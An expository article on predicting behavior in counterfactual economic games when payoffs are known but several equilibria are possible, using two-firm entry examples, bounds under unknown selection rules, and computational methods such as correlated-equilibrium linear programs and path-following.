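# Predicting behavior in a changed game when payoffs are known but several equilibria are possible

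## Why known payoffs may not determine behavior

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, an airline deciding whether to open a route has to consider that other airlines might open it too. Each player chooses an action, and the combination of everyone's actions determines each player's payoff, which is what that player gains or loses. For a firm, the payoff is usually profit. Machine learning researchers call it a reward.

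Economists often estimate payoffs from behavior. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, used airlines' entry decisions to estimate how much each airline's presence in a market lowers its competitors' profits. One purpose of such estimates is to predict which airlines would serve a route if the government subsidized it, or if a rule that kept some of them out were lifted. The counterfactual game is the game as it would be after such a change.

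With a single decision maker, payoffs are nearly enough to predict behavior. The analyst adds the subsidy to the payoff and checks which action now has the highest payoff. This doesn't work with several players, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. A player's best response is the action that maximizes the player's payoff given what the player expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. A strategy is pure if the player chooses one action with certainty, and mixed if the player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

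Analysts commonly predict that players will be in a Nash equilibrium, but many games have more than one. For example, if everyone drives on the same side of the road, nobody gains by switching, whether that side is the left or the right. Payoffs do not determine the selection rule, which is the set of probabilities with which players end up in each equilibrium.

### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns a profit of v. Each firm has its own v, which is independent of the other's and equally likely to be any value from -1 to 2. Both firms know both values. A rival's entry lowers a firm's profit by 1, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. This is a simplified version of the entry game that *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) uses to survey the field.

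A firm with v below 0 stays out whatever its rival does. A firm with v above 1 always enters, because it makes money even if its rival enters too. A firm with v between 0 and 1 wants to enter only if its rival stays out. Each of these three ranges has probability 1/3, so each of the nine combinations in the table has probability 1/9.

| | Firm 2: v below 0 | Firm 2: v from 0 to 1 | Firm 2: v above 1 |
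|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: v below 0** | no entry | firm 2 enters | firm 2 enters |
| **Firm 1: v from 0 to 1** | firm 1 enters | firm 1 or firm 2 enters | firm 2 enters |
| **Firm 1: v above 1** | firm 1 enters | firm 1 enters | both enter |

Eight cells have one equilibrium. The middle cell is the multiplicity region, the payoff values at which the game has more than one. For example, suppose v is 0.4 for firm 1 and 0.7 for firm 2. If firm 1 is in, firm 2 would lose 0.3 by entering, so it stays out. If firm 2 is in, firm 1 would lose 0.6 by entering, so it stays out. Either firm can therefore be the sole entrant in equilibrium. Firm 2 would earn more as the sole entrant than firm 1 would, but equilibrium requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its own decision.

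Let L be the probability that firm 1 is the entrant when both firms are in the middle range. Firm 1 enters for certain in four of the nine cells, so its overall probability of entry is 4/9 + L/9. This is 0.444 if firm 2 is always the entrant when both are in the middle range, and 0.556 if firm 1 always is.

Now suppose the government pays 0.5 to any firm that enters. Profits as sole entrant then run from -0.5 to 2.5, and a firm falls into the low, middle and high ranges with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Firm 1 enters whenever it is in the high range (1/2) and whenever it is in the middle range and its rival is in the low one (1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18). When both are in the middle range (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9), it enters with some new probability L'. Its total probability of entry is 5/9 + L'/9, which lies between 0.556 and 0.667. An analyst who knows the payoffs and how they are distributed cannot narrow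 that interval without an assumption about L'. The change in firm 1's entry is even more uncertain, because the probability that it enters when both firms are in the middle range may also change. If that probability was 1 before the subsidy and is 0 afterwards, firm 1 enters as often as it did before.

### Payoffs, shocks and selection

Three separate gaps in the analyst's knowledge can make a prediction uncertain, and more data or better estimates do not close them all.

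One unknown is the payoffs, here the range of v and the loss of 1 from competition. In practice the analyst has to infer these numbers, and many values may fit the data equally well. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, and Kline and Tamer (2024) count it as a separate unknown in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*. Uncertainty about payoffs can be enough to make a prediction unreliable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2017) studied dynamic games, in which firms look ahead over many periods, and found counterfactuals that cannot be determined from the data even with multiplicity set aside. In these cases, an equilibrium of the changed game under one payoff function that fits the data is not an equilibrium under another that fits equally well.

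Payoffs also include shocks, which the players see and the analyst does not. A firm knows its own v in a given town, but the analyst may know only the town's population, the firm's distance from its nearest depot, and how v varies among firms of that kind. Shocks rule out a definite prediction for any one town, but they do little to reduce the accuracy of a predicted average if the analyst knows their distribution. The 4/9 above is such an average.

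Suppose the analyst knows the payoffs exactly and also sees the shocks, so that everyone knows the values 0.4 and 0.7. There are still two possible answers to who enters, because the selection rule remains unknown. Jun and Pinkse (2020), in *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games*, studied prediction in games of this type, where players know one another's payoffs and use pure strategies. In their abstract for a talk that Pinkse gave in Rotterdam, listed in Tinbergen Institute's *Rotterdam Seminars Econometric Institute* (2016), they write that multiple equilibria make prediction difficult "even if the payoff structure is known in its entirety". They show that, in general, one can derive only a range for the probability of an outcome.

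Payoffs and equilibrium selection are also hard to tell apart in the data. De Paula illustrates this with an example by the economist Boyan Jovanovic, in which two people each decide whether to take part in something. Each person who takes part gives up an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and gains θ, which is less than 1, only if the other takes part too. Both staying out is always an equilibrium. Both taking part is also an equilibrium when each would give up less than θ, which happens with probability θ². If people choose to take part with probability λ when both equilibria are possible, the analyst will see both taking part in a share λθ² of cases. A share of 0.25 could mean that θ is 0.5 and people always take part when both equilibria are possible, or that θ is 0.8 and they do so only 39 percent of the time. The identified set, meaning all parameter values consistent with the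 data and assumptions, contains every θ from 0.5 up to (but not including) 1, and more observations will not shrink it.

If a campaign persuaded every pair to take part whenever both would gain, participation would rise from 0.25 to 0.64 when θ is 0.8 but would not change when θ is 0.5.

Once the analyst knows the payoffs, past selection is often easy to recover. With θ = 0.8, the data imply λ = 0.39. In the entry game, if firm 1 entered half of all markets before the subsidy, then 4/9 + L/9 = 1/2, so L = 0.5. These values describe selection in the old game. De Paula quotes Berry, Pakes and Ostrovsky, who had developed estimators for dynamic games, as saying that their assumptions allow researchers to identify from the data the equilibrium firms played in the past, but not the one that would follow a new policy. Researchers can still use the estimates to work out what could happen under the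 new policy.

### The general formula

Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, write the prediction for an entry game in a way that keeps these pieces apart. In slightly more general notation, let w be one draw of everyone's payoffs in the counterfactual game, shocks included. Let g stand for an equilibrium of the game at w, let s(g | w) be the probability that the players select it, and let q(y | g, w) be the probability that it produces the outcome y. The predicted probability of y is then

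P(y) = average over w of Σ s(g | w) × q(y | g, w),

where the sum runs over all equilibria g at that w. Estimated payoffs supply the list of equilibria and the values of q, and the distribution of shocks supplies the average. Nothing in the payoffs supplies s, except where there is only one equilibrium and s must be 1. In a pure equilibrium q is either 1 or 0. For the event that firm 1 enters after the subsidy, the cells with a single equilibrium contribute 5/9 and the middle cell contributes L'/9.

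The rule s may vary with w. Firms might leave the market to whichever would earn more, or to the one with the older brand, so L and L' are best read as averages over the middle cell. The subsidy also changes which markets are in that cell. With the subsidy, it contains the markets where both firms' unsubsidized profits lie between -0.5 and 0.5, and only a quarter of these were in the middle cell before the subsidy. Setting L' equal to L is therefore a substantive assumption about how firms behave.

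### Outcomes that selection cannot touch

The probabilities of some outcomes don't depend on the missing rule. If every equilibrium at w gives y the same probability, the selection probabilities all multiply that same number and sum to 1, so they drop out of the formula.

The number of entrants is the standard example of an outcome that does not depend on equilibrium selection, because exactly one firm enters in the middle cell under either selection. The expected number of entrants is (4/9 + L/9) + (4/9 + (1 - L)/9) = 1 before the subsidy and 10/9 + 1/9 = 1.222 after it, for any L and L'. Selection also does not affect the chance that nobody serves the market, which falls from 1/9 to 1/36, or the expected cost of the program, which is 0.5 × 1.222 = 0.611 per market. A finance ministry could therefore budget for the subsidy without a theory of which firm enters in the middle cell, but firm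 1's shareholders would need one to value their company.

Since the early 1990s, economists have used this property to estimate entry models without a selection rule, by having the model predict how many firms enter but not which ones. De Paula cites such studies of car dealers and airlines. Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues (2014) point out in *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games* that this approach loses information because it groups different outcomes together.

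Even when every equilibrium has the same number of entrants, total profit can depend on which firms enter. If the more profitable firm always takes the disputed market, the entrant there earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/3 if the less profitable firm always does. The number of entrants can also vary across equilibria when firms differ in how much they reduce each other's profits. Suppose there is one large firm and two small ones. The large firm's presence makes entry unprofitable for either small firm. The small firms do not reduce each other's profits, but together they make entry unprofitable for the large firm. Only the large firm enters in one equilibrium, while both small firms enter in another.

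Mixed strategies further weaken the case for ignoring selection. Kline and Tamer show that in a two-firm market with three equilibria, two with a sole entrant and one in which both firms randomize, the expected number of entrants, the chance of any entry and total profits can all depend on which equilibrium is selected. The same happens here. When v is 0.4 for firm 1 and 0.7 for firm 2, firm 1 enters with probability 0.7 and firm 2 with probability 0.4 in one equilibrium. Each firm's probability leaves its rival indifferent about entering, so the firm with less to gain enters more often. Nobody enters 18 percent of the time, both enter 28 percent of the time, and each firm's expected profit is zero. If firms always randomized in the middle cell, the chance of an unserved market after the subsidy would be 1/18, twice the figure for pure strategies. The expected number of entrants would change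 much less, by at most 1/54 in either direction. Whether the analyst can ignore selection thus depends on the outcome of interest and on which strategies the analyst is willing to rule out.

### When players encourage each other

In the entry game, each firm's action discourages the other's, and selection mostly determines which firm enters. In other games, one player's action makes the same action more attractive to others. For example, radio stations may want to run their commercials at the same time as their rivals, and they can cluster at one moment or at another.

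In a variant of the two-firm example, a second entrant raises the first one's profit by 1, as when two shops draw customers to the same street, and v is uniform from -2 to 1. If v is below -1, a firm stays out. If v is between -1 and 0, it enters only if the other firm does, and if v is above 0, it always enters. Both firms are in the middle range with probability 1/9, as before, but the pure equilibria there are now for both to enter or for neither to enter. If M is the probability that both enter in that case, each firm's overall probability of entry is 4/9 + M/9. This formula has the same form as before, but the two firms' probabilities no longer offset each other, so the expected number of entrants is 8/9 + 2M/9, which ranges from 0.889 to 1.111.

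Both firms also prefer the equilibrium in which they enter together. In the disputed cell, each earns 0.5 on average if both enter and nothing if both stay out, so a selection rule that favors staying out leaves both worse off.

Firms may stay out even when both would gain by entering together. Suppose v is -0.7 for both firms. Each earns 0.3 if both enter but loses 0.7 if it enters alone, so a firm should enter only if it thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to enter. Two cautious firms can therefore stay out indefinitely, and each is right to do so given what it expects. Still, as de Paula notes, many authors regard equilibria that are better for everyone as more likely, and he adds that research on married couples supports the view that couples avoid wasteful ones. The game theorist Roger Myerson, whom de Paula quotes, held that anything that draws the players' attention to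 one equilibrium can make them expect it and so bring it about, and that psychology and culture explain which one arises. On that view, announcing a policy might change which equilibrium firms reach, apart from any effect of the money.

Behavior can differ greatly between equilibria of the same game. de Paula gives a numerical example in which two players have identical payoffs, and each gains much more from acting if the other acts. Each sees only its own shock and must guess how likely the other is to act. In one equilibrium each player acts with probability 0.047, in another with probability 0.204, and in a third almost surely. Bajari, Hong, Krainer and Nekipelov also found several equilibria when they estimated a model of stock analysts' recommendations for the period before Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general of New York, began investigating analysts' conflicts of interest. In one of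 these equilibria, ratings were far more favorable than those analysts gave after the investigations.

Games with mutual encouragement have a smallest equilibrium and a largest, with all others in between. Borkovsky and colleagues describe how Echenique and Komunjer used this ordering to study export limits that the exporting country accepts voluntarily, which raised prices in both the smallest and the largest equilibrium. Such a result establishes the direction of an effect only if the way firms select an equilibrium doesn't change. In the two-shop example, a subsidy of 0.1 raises the expected number of entrants from 0.889 to 0.978 if firms in the disputed cell always stay out, and from 1.111 to 1.200 if they always enter. If they used to enter but the new scheme makes them wary of each other and they stay out, the number falls from 1.111 to 0.978, even though the subsidy has made entry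 more profitable for both.

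## Specifying the changed game and finding its equilibria

A policy such as "subsidize entry" leaves much of the counterfactual game unspecified, including who can enter and the size of the subsidy relative to profits. Kline and Tamer list six choices that complete the description: the players, their available actions, the payoffs, the distribution of the factors behind those payoffs, the solution concept and the outcome of interest. A solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, is a rule that determines which behavior counts as possible given the payoffs. Past behavior enters the prediction only through the estimated parameters, so the analyst has to supply everything else.

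### Players, actions and payoffs

Removing a player is usually easier than adding one, because the estimated payoffs already cover what the remaining firms earn without it. Kline and Tamer did this with US airline routes in the last quarter of 2023. They grouped the carriers into two players, low-cost airlines and all others, and removed each in turn. With one player left, there is no need to choose among equilibria, but the predicted ranges are still wide because many payoff values fit the data. They estimate that between 9.3 and 34.7 percent of low to mid-sized markets would have no service without the low-cost airlines, and between 23.6 and 64.0 percent without the others. In the data, 16.1 percent had no service.

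An analyst who has seen only markets with two potential entrants has to extrapolate to predict what happens when a third arrives. Kline and Tamer write out the obvious approach, which assumes that each additional rival lowers profit by the same amount. If v is 1.5 for all three firms and each rival lowers profit by 1, a firm earns 0.5 against one rival and loses 0.5 against two. Exactly two firms enter, and there are three pure equilibria, one for each firm that might stay out. But the first rival may lower profit more than the second, because it ends a monopoly. If the second lowers profit by only another 0.3, each firm earns 0.2 against two rivals, so all three enter and there is only one equilibrium. Data from two-firm markets fit both assumptions equally well. The analyst also has to decide how the newcomer's v varies from market to market, perhaps by assuming that it resembles the v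 of existing firms.

A policy can also remove an action, as when a town bans large stores and leaves retailers to choose between a small store and none. Any equilibrium in which nobody opened a large store remains an equilibrium, because the ban only removes ways of deviating. An outcome that was not an equilibrium can become one if opening a large store was the only profitable deviation from it. To find these new equilibria, the analyst needs to know what the retailers that chose large stores would earn from small ones. The data show only that these retailers preferred large stores, so any estimate of those earnings depends on the assumed form of the payoffs and the assumed distribution of shocks.

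Adding a subsidy to the payoffs is simple only if the analyst can express it in the same units as the estimated payoffs. Entry decisions show whether profit is positive but not its size in dollars, and Kline and Tamer could not recover the scale of airline profits from their data. They therefore raised the profitability of entry by the largest estimated gain from operating in a market of above-median size, rather than by a dollar amount. They note that better data could determine the scale. For example, the data could include a variable that raises costs by a known amount.

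### Shocks, information and the outcome of interest

The distribution of observed and unobserved factors determines which markets the prediction covers. An analyst can set town population to one value, raise it by the same amount everywhere, or leave it as it is. The analyst can also fix the unobserved factors at particular values or draw them from their estimated distribution. Drawing from that distribution assumes that the policy doesn't change it. If a subsidy attracts firms with weaker business plans than those in the data, the assumption fails even if the profit function is correct.

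Players' information also affects the game. In the two-firm example, both firms know both values of v, but in other markets each may know only its own. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, developed a method for cases where the analyst doesn't know what the players know. They assume that the players' information and the distribution of the underlying conditions stay the same when the game changes. The assumption about information would be a poor one for a policy that makes firms publish their costs.

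The outcome of interest can be the probability that a particular firm enters, the number of entrants, the cost of a subsidy, firms' profits, or several of these. Predicting some outcomes requires information that the game does not contain. For instance, airlines' estimated payoffs don't include what passengers gain from lower fares, so a regulator who wants to predict total welfare has to model that gain separately.

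### Predictions for a random market and for a known one

Jun and Pinkse distinguish several types of counterfactual. The ranges they derive are sharp bounds, meaning that tightening them would require further assumptions. In the two-firm example, the answer depends partly on whether the analyst knows what happened in the market before.

For a market drawn at random, the probability that firm 1 enters after the subsidy of 0.5 lies between 0.556 and 0.667. Both bounds are higher for markets where firm 1 was the sole entrant before the subsidy. We assume that each firm's v stays the same and that, before the subsidy, firm 1 was the entrant half the time at every pair of values in the middle cell. The past outcome makes high values of firm 1's v more likely and high values of firm 2's v less likely. Firm 1 is then certain to enter in 85.7 percent of such markets and certain to stay out in 3.6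 percent. In the remaining 10.7 percent, either firm could be the sole entrant, so the probability that firm 1 enters lies between 0.857 and 0.964.

The 3.6 percent are markets in which the subsidy drives firm 1 out. For example, suppose v is 0.4 for firm 1 and 0.7 for firm 2, and firm 1 was the entrant. The subsidy raises these values to 0.9 and 1.2. Firm 2 now makes money even against a rival, so it enters, and firm 1 leaves because it would lose 0.1 by staying. An analyst who predicts only the average rate of entry would miss this exit, because firm 1's average rate can't fall in this example.

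A past outcome is useful only if the conditions that produced it persist. If firms draw new values of v every year, we can't infer this year's shocks from last year's entrant. Past outcomes can also be evidence of how an equilibrium is selected. Firm 1 may have won a disputed market because it had the older brand, and that advantage may remain. But in two thirds of the markets in the 10.7 percent, firm 2 would have lost money before the subsidy even as the sole entrant, so firm 1's presence there is not evidence of which firm enters when either could profit alone.

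Analysts also have to distinguish between fixing a player's action and observing it. If a regulator bars firm 2 from every market, firm 1 enters whenever its v is above 0, which happens in 66.7 percent of markets. But in markets where firm 2 chose to stay out before the subsidy, firm 1 entered 77.8 percent of the time, assuming the same even split of disputed markets. The second figure is higher because firm 1's presence is often the reason firm 2 stays out. An analyst who used it to predict the effect of the ban would overestimate firm 1's entry.

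### Choosing a solution concept

The solution concept used to predict behavior can differ from the one used to estimate payoffs. Kline and Tamer cite one justification for Nash equilibrium, which is that players reach it after a long process of learning. This makes sense for airlines that have competed on the same routes for years, but less so for the first months of an unfamiliar policy, when no airline has seen how the others will respond.

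Rationalizability is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. A player's action must be a best response to some belief about what the others will do, and that belief can include only actions the others could have good reason to choose. In the middle cell of the entry game, either firm might enter because it expects its rival to stay out, or stay out because it expects its rival to enter. All four combinations are therefore possible, including both firms entering and both staying out. After the subsidy, the probability that neither firm serves a market could be anywhere from 2.8 to 13.9 percent, compared with exactly 2.8 percent in pure Nash equilibrium.

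A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of recommended actions in which each player is willing to follow their recommendation if the others follow theirs. A traffic light is the usual example, since each driver obeys because the other driver probably will too. Players might respond to any related signals, such as industry news, so no actual adviser is needed. Kline and Tamer favor this concept for counterfactuals because it includes every outcome that could arise from selecting among Nash equilibria and is easier to compute.

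An analyst could instead specify a learning rule. Suppose each firm chooses its best response to what its rival did last year, with v again at 0.4 and 0.7 and no subsidy. If both start outside the market, both enter the next year, both leave the year after, and the cycle repeats forever. If they instead take turns deciding, the first to move enters and the other stays out. A learning rule can therefore give a single prediction when there are several equilibria, but that prediction depends on the starting point and on the timing of decisions, which payoff estimates don't include.

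Predicting with a weaker equilibrium concept protects against some mistakes about the new environment, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimated payoffs. If the analyst estimated payoffs by assuming Nash equilibrium and the firms were not in one, those payoffs may be wrong. The choice of concept may also make little difference in practice. Kline and Tamer estimated their airline model under pure Nash equilibrium, and their predictions under that concept and under correlated equilibrium were basically the same.

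### Checking every combination of actions

Once the game is fully specified, the analyst has to find its equilibria. Some algorithms can miss an equilibrium, in which case the predicted range may be too narrow, and the analyst can't tell from the output. Others find a larger set that contains all the equilibria, so the predicted range may be too wide, but it includes every equilibrium outcome.

In a small game, the simplest method is to check, for every combination of actions, whether any player would gain by deviating. This finds every pure equilibrium or proves that there is none. The two-firm game has four combinations, but a game in which n firms each decide whether to enter has 2ⁿ, which is 1,048,576 for twenty firms. The analyst also has to repeat the check for every draw of the shocks.

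A change to the game can also leave it without a pure equilibrium. Kline and Tamer give an example with an odd number of firms arranged in a circle, where each firm wants to enter exactly when the next one stays out. With three firms, if firm 1 enters, firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 enters, so firm 1 should have stayed out. If firm 1 stays out, the same reasoning shows that it should have entered. If firm 3 is the newcomer, the old game had one pure equilibrium, in which firm 2 entered because it had no rival it cared about, and firm 1 stayed out. An analyst who allowed only pure strategies because they fitted the old data would have no prediction for the new game.

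A finite game always has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize, but finding every equilibrium is harder. Each of n firms may enter, stay out or randomize, which gives 3ⁿ cases. In each case, the analyst has to find probabilities that leave every randomizing firm indifferent between entering and staying out. The equations for these probabilities are linear and easy to solve with two firms, but with three or more they can involve products of the unknown probabilities and have several solutions.

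A common shortcut is to start from a random guess, let players switch to their best responses until nobody wants to change, and repeat this from many starting points. This takes little computation, and any outcome where the switching stops is an equilibrium, but the search can miss some equilibria. If the process reaches a particular equilibrium from only 1 percent of starting points, 100 independent restarts have a 37 percent chance of missing it.

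Restarting the iteration from more points doesn't help find unstable equilibria. In de Paula's example with three equilibria, the middle one is at 0.204. If the two players start just below it, they respond by acting less often and move toward 0.047. If they start just above it, they move toward 1. Iteration reaches the middle equilibrium only if it starts exactly there.

### Iterating from the top and the bottom

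When players' actions reinforce each other, the analyst can find the largest and smallest equilibria by choosing where to start. To find the largest, the analyst starts with every player taking the highest action, such as entering, and repeatedly lets each switch to its best response. Some may leave, which makes entry less attractive to the rest, so more may leave, but nobody who has left will want to return. The process stops at the largest equilibrium. Starting with everyone outside leads to the smallest one in the same way. All other equilibria lie between these two, so if the two are the same, the game has only one equilibrium.

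In the two-shop example with v at -0.7 for both, starting from the top leaves both shops in, and starting from the bottom leaves both out. Neither run finds the equilibrium in which each shop enters with probability 0.7, which lies between these two extremes. The method is fast because, with n shops, each run needs at most n rounds of changes.

*What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (Jia 2008) uses this kind of structure to study competition between Kmart and Wal-Mart in more than 2,000 markets. Each chain chooses where to open stores, and nearby stores of the same chain can share costs such as delivery and advertising. The chain therefore can't decide on each market separately, and it has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of locations. Jia searched for sets that satisfy a necessary condition for being the most profitable, rather than searching for the most profitable set directly. The smallest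 and largest such sets are easy to find, and the most profitable set lies between them.

Competition between the chains poses another difficulty, because a store from one chain makes the other less likely to enter that market. Jia solved this by reversing the order of one chain's choices, counting the markets Wal-Mart leaves alone rather than those it enters. More Kmart stores then go together with more markets left alone by Wal-Mart, so the choices reinforce each other. Iterating from one end of this order leads to the equilibrium best for Kmart, and from the other end to the one best for Wal-Mart. Jia estimated the model using the equilibrium most profitable for Kmart and checked the estimates against two other equilibria.

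The reversal works only for two chains. With three, reversing one chain's choices solves the problem between it and the other two, but those two still discourage each other. The method also fails if a chain's stores in different markets take so many customers from each other that the loss outweighs the benefit of being close together.

Even when the method works, the extreme equilibria give the highest and lowest values only for outcomes that move in one direction as the game goes from one extreme to the other, such as the number of Kmart stores. The total number of firms may not. In the entry game with v at 0.4 and 0.7, exactly one firm enters at each extreme, but the expected number is 1.1 in the equilibrium where both randomize.

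### Correlated equilibrium as a linear program

Correlated equilibrium lets the analyst cover all Nash equilibria without finding them, because each one is also a correlated equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of recommended actions. For the two-firm game, let p₁₀ be the probability that only firm 1 enters, p₀₁ that only firm 2 enters, p₁₁ that both enter and p₀₀ that neither does. These four probabilities can't be negative and must sum to 1. Four more conditions ensure that each firm is willing to follow each recommendation.

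| Firm and recommendation | Condition | With v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, enter | v₁p₁₀ ≥ (1 - v₁)p₁₁ | 0.4p₁₀ ≥ 0.6p₁₁ |
| Firm 1, stay out | v₁p₀₀ ≤ (1 - v₁)p₀₁ | 0.4p₀₀ ≤ 0.6p₀₁ |
| Firm 2, enter | v₂p₀₁ ≥ (1 - v₂)p₁₁ | 0.7p₀₁ ≥ 0.3p₁₁ |
| Firm 2, stay out | v₂p₀₀ ≤ (1 - v₂)p₁₀ | 0.7p₀₀ ≤ 0.3p₁₀ |

In the first row, for example, firm 1 knows that if it is told to enter, its rival may have been told the same. Firm 1 is willing to enter only if its gain from entering alone is at least as large as its loss when both enter, each weighted by its probability.

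All these conditions are linear in the unknowns, so finding the highest or lowest value of an outcome is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. For example, the highest probability that nobody enters is the maximum of p₀₀. The conditions require p₀₁ to be at least 2/3 of p₀₀ and p₁₀ to be at least 7/3 of it. With p₁₁ set to 0, the four probabilities sum to at least 4p₀₀. They must sum to 1, so p₀₀ can be at most 0.25. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 0.341 for p₁₁.

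The expected number of entrants is 1 + p₁₁ - p₀₀, which the linear program bounds between 0.75 and 1.341. In Nash equilibrium it lies between 1 and 1.1, and the probability that nobody enters is at most 0.18. The linear program's range contains every Nash outcome, under any selection rule, but can be much wider. An analyst who is confident that the firms choose independently would lose precision by using the linear program, in exchange for easier computation.

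The linear program also becomes large as players are added. With n potential entrants, it has 2n conditions and 2ⁿ unknown probabilities, and the analyst has to solve it for many values of the payoffs. Kline and Tamer reduce this work by computing the highest and lowest outcomes in advance for a grid of payoffs, then drawing payoffs from the estimated model and looking up the answers. Their computations for the two-player airline game took less than an hour on consumer hardware. The grid can give wrong answers near payoff values where an equilibrium appears or disappears, so it has to be fine enough for those errors to have little effect on the averages.

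### Bounding outcomes without listing equilibria

In larger games, an analyst may be able to write down the conditions for equilibrium but not find every solution. Reguant (2016), in *Bounding Equilibria in Counterfactual Analysis*, proposes putting the conditions into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest values of an outcome that the conditions allow.

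The entry game shows how such a program can work. Let a₁ be 1 if firm 1 enters and 0 if it doesn't, and define a₂ in the same way for firm 2. Firm 1's decision is a best response if

v₁ - a₂ ≥ -M(1 - a₁) and v₁ - a₂ ≤ Ma₁,

where M is a number larger than any possible profit or loss. If a₁ is 1, the first condition requires that firm 1 doesn't lose money by entering, and the second has no effect. If a₁ is 0, the second condition requires that firm 1 couldn't make money by entering, and the first has no effect. Firm 2 has the same two conditions with the subscripts exchanged. At v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = 0.7, minimizing and maximizing a₁ gives 0 and 1, while doing the same for a₁ + a₂ gives 1 both times. The program finds both ranges without listing the equilibria.

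In more complex games, some conditions are not linear. A relaxation replaces them with looser linear ones that every equilibrium still satisfies. The resulting bounds contain every equilibrium outcome but may also contain outcomes that no equilibrium produces. Reguant gives examples from discrete choice models, dynamic games and multi-unit auctions, and shows that an analyst can narrow the bounds by adding conditions that the equilibrium should satisfy.

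Integer programs can take very long to solve, and the time may grow exponentially with the number of integer variables. The analyst can stop early and still get a valid range, because standard solvers keep track of a limit that the true maximum or minimum cannot pass. The main risk is that a loose relaxation makes the range too wide to be useful. The analyst may then be unable to tell whether the outcome is truly uncertain or the approximation is poor.

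### Following a path of equilibria

In a dynamic game, a strategy specifies what a firm will do in every situation it might face, such as each combination of its own and its rival's experience. These games usually have too many combinations of strategies to check one by one. Path-following treats the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations and traces how the solution moves as one parameter changes. The analyst starts at a parameter value where an equilibrium is easy to compute and takes small steps along the curve of solutions. The curve may bend back, so the method has to let the parameter fall as well as rise. If the curve passes the same parameter value three times, the game has at least three equilibria at that value.

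Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010) used path-following to study two firms whose costs fall as they gain experience and rise as they forget what they learned. They traced equilibria as the rate of forgetting changed and found several equilibria at some rates. They also proved that a standard algorithm, which repeatedly updates each firm's strategy in response to its rival's, cannot converge to equilibria on the stretches where the path of equilibria bends back, no matter how many starting points are tried. Path-following can find these equilibria.

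Path-following can still miss equilibria that lie on a separate curve from the one the analyst is tracing. Tracing paths in several parameters and from several starting points makes it more likely to find such curves, but doesn't rule out others. The equations also have to be smooth enough for small steps to work, and each step requires solving a system that may have hundreds or thousands of unknowns. The path doesn't determine which equilibrium firms will play. Aguirregabiria (2009), in *A Method for Implementing Counterfactual Experiments in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, uses continuity to predict this, which requires the further assumption that equilibrium selection doesn't jump as the parameters change.

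## Bounds that allow any equilibrium to be played

An analyst who has found the equilibria of the changed game, but has no theory of which one the players will choose, can still report the lowest and highest values that an outcome could take. These bounds hold under every selection rule. Kline and Tamer describe how to compute them when the payoffs are uncertain too:

1. Take one set of payoff parameters that fits the data, and draw many markets from the distribution of shocks.
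2. In each market, find the lowest and highest value of the outcome over all equilibria and all mixtures of them.
3. Average the lowest values over the markets, and average the highest values separately.
4. Do the same for every other set of parameters in the identified set, and keep the smallest of the low averages and the largest of the high ones.
5. Repeat all of this for many plausible versions of the identified set, to allow for sampling error.

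The second step includes mixtures because firms in identical markets may play different equilibria. Mixtures never extend the range of a probability or an expected value, since a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged.

In the two-firm example, the analyst knows the payoffs exactly, so only the first three steps apply. These steps reproduce the range of 0.556 to 0.667 for firm 1's probability of entry after the subsidy.

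The expected number of entrants is exactly 1.222 if firms use only pure strategies. If the analyst also allows firms to randomize, it can be anywhere from 1.204 to 1.241. In a disputed market where both firms randomize, the expected number of entrants is v₁ + v₂, with the subsidy included in both values. This sum is above 1 in half of the disputed markets and below 1 in the other half. The average across all markets is highest if firms randomize only when the sum is above 1, and lowest if they randomize only when it is below 1. If firms randomized in every disputed market, the two effects would cancel and the average would be 1.222 again. An analyst who tried only that selection rule would wrongly conclude that mixed strategies make no difference.

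For the last step, Kline and Tamer use a Bayesian posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible identified set given the sample. They draw many identified sets from it, compute the bounds for each, and report the average lower and upper bounds, along with a somewhat wider 95 percent range. They prove that the bounds approach the correct values as the sample grows, provided that the estimated set of payoffs does too. A proof was needed because equilibria can appear or vanish abruptly, for example when a firm's v passes 1. The result requires that markets exactly on such a boundary have probability zero.

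### What could happen and what must happen

Kline and Tamer call the complete prediction a counterfactual predictive distribution set. When payoffs are known, it lists each possible set of outcomes and its probability. The two-firm game after the subsidy, with pure strategies, gives the following list.

| What can happen in equilibrium | Share of markets |
|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 1/36 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 11/36 |
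| Only firm 2 enters | 11/36 |
| Both enter | 9/36 |
| Either firm 1 or firm 2 enters alone | 4/36 |

If the payoffs are uncertain, each set of payoffs that fits the data gives one such list, and the prediction is the collection of all these lists.

The list gives the probability that each outcome must occur and the probability that it could. Firm 1 must be the sole entrant in 11/36 of markets, or 30.6 percent. It could be the sole entrant in 15/36, or 41.7 percent, because the disputed markets also count. Neither set of probabilities sums to one across the four outcomes. The probabilities that an outcome could occur sum to 40/36, because each disputed market counts twice, and the probabilities that an outcome must occur sum to 32/36.

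The distinction is useful for outcomes that an average does not show. Suppose firm 1's bank wants to know in what share of markets the firm will earn at least 0.5 after the subsidy. The firm must earn that much in 44.4 percent of markets and could in 50 percent. The difference is the disputed markets in which firm 1 would earn between 0.5 and 1 as the sole entrant and nothing otherwise.

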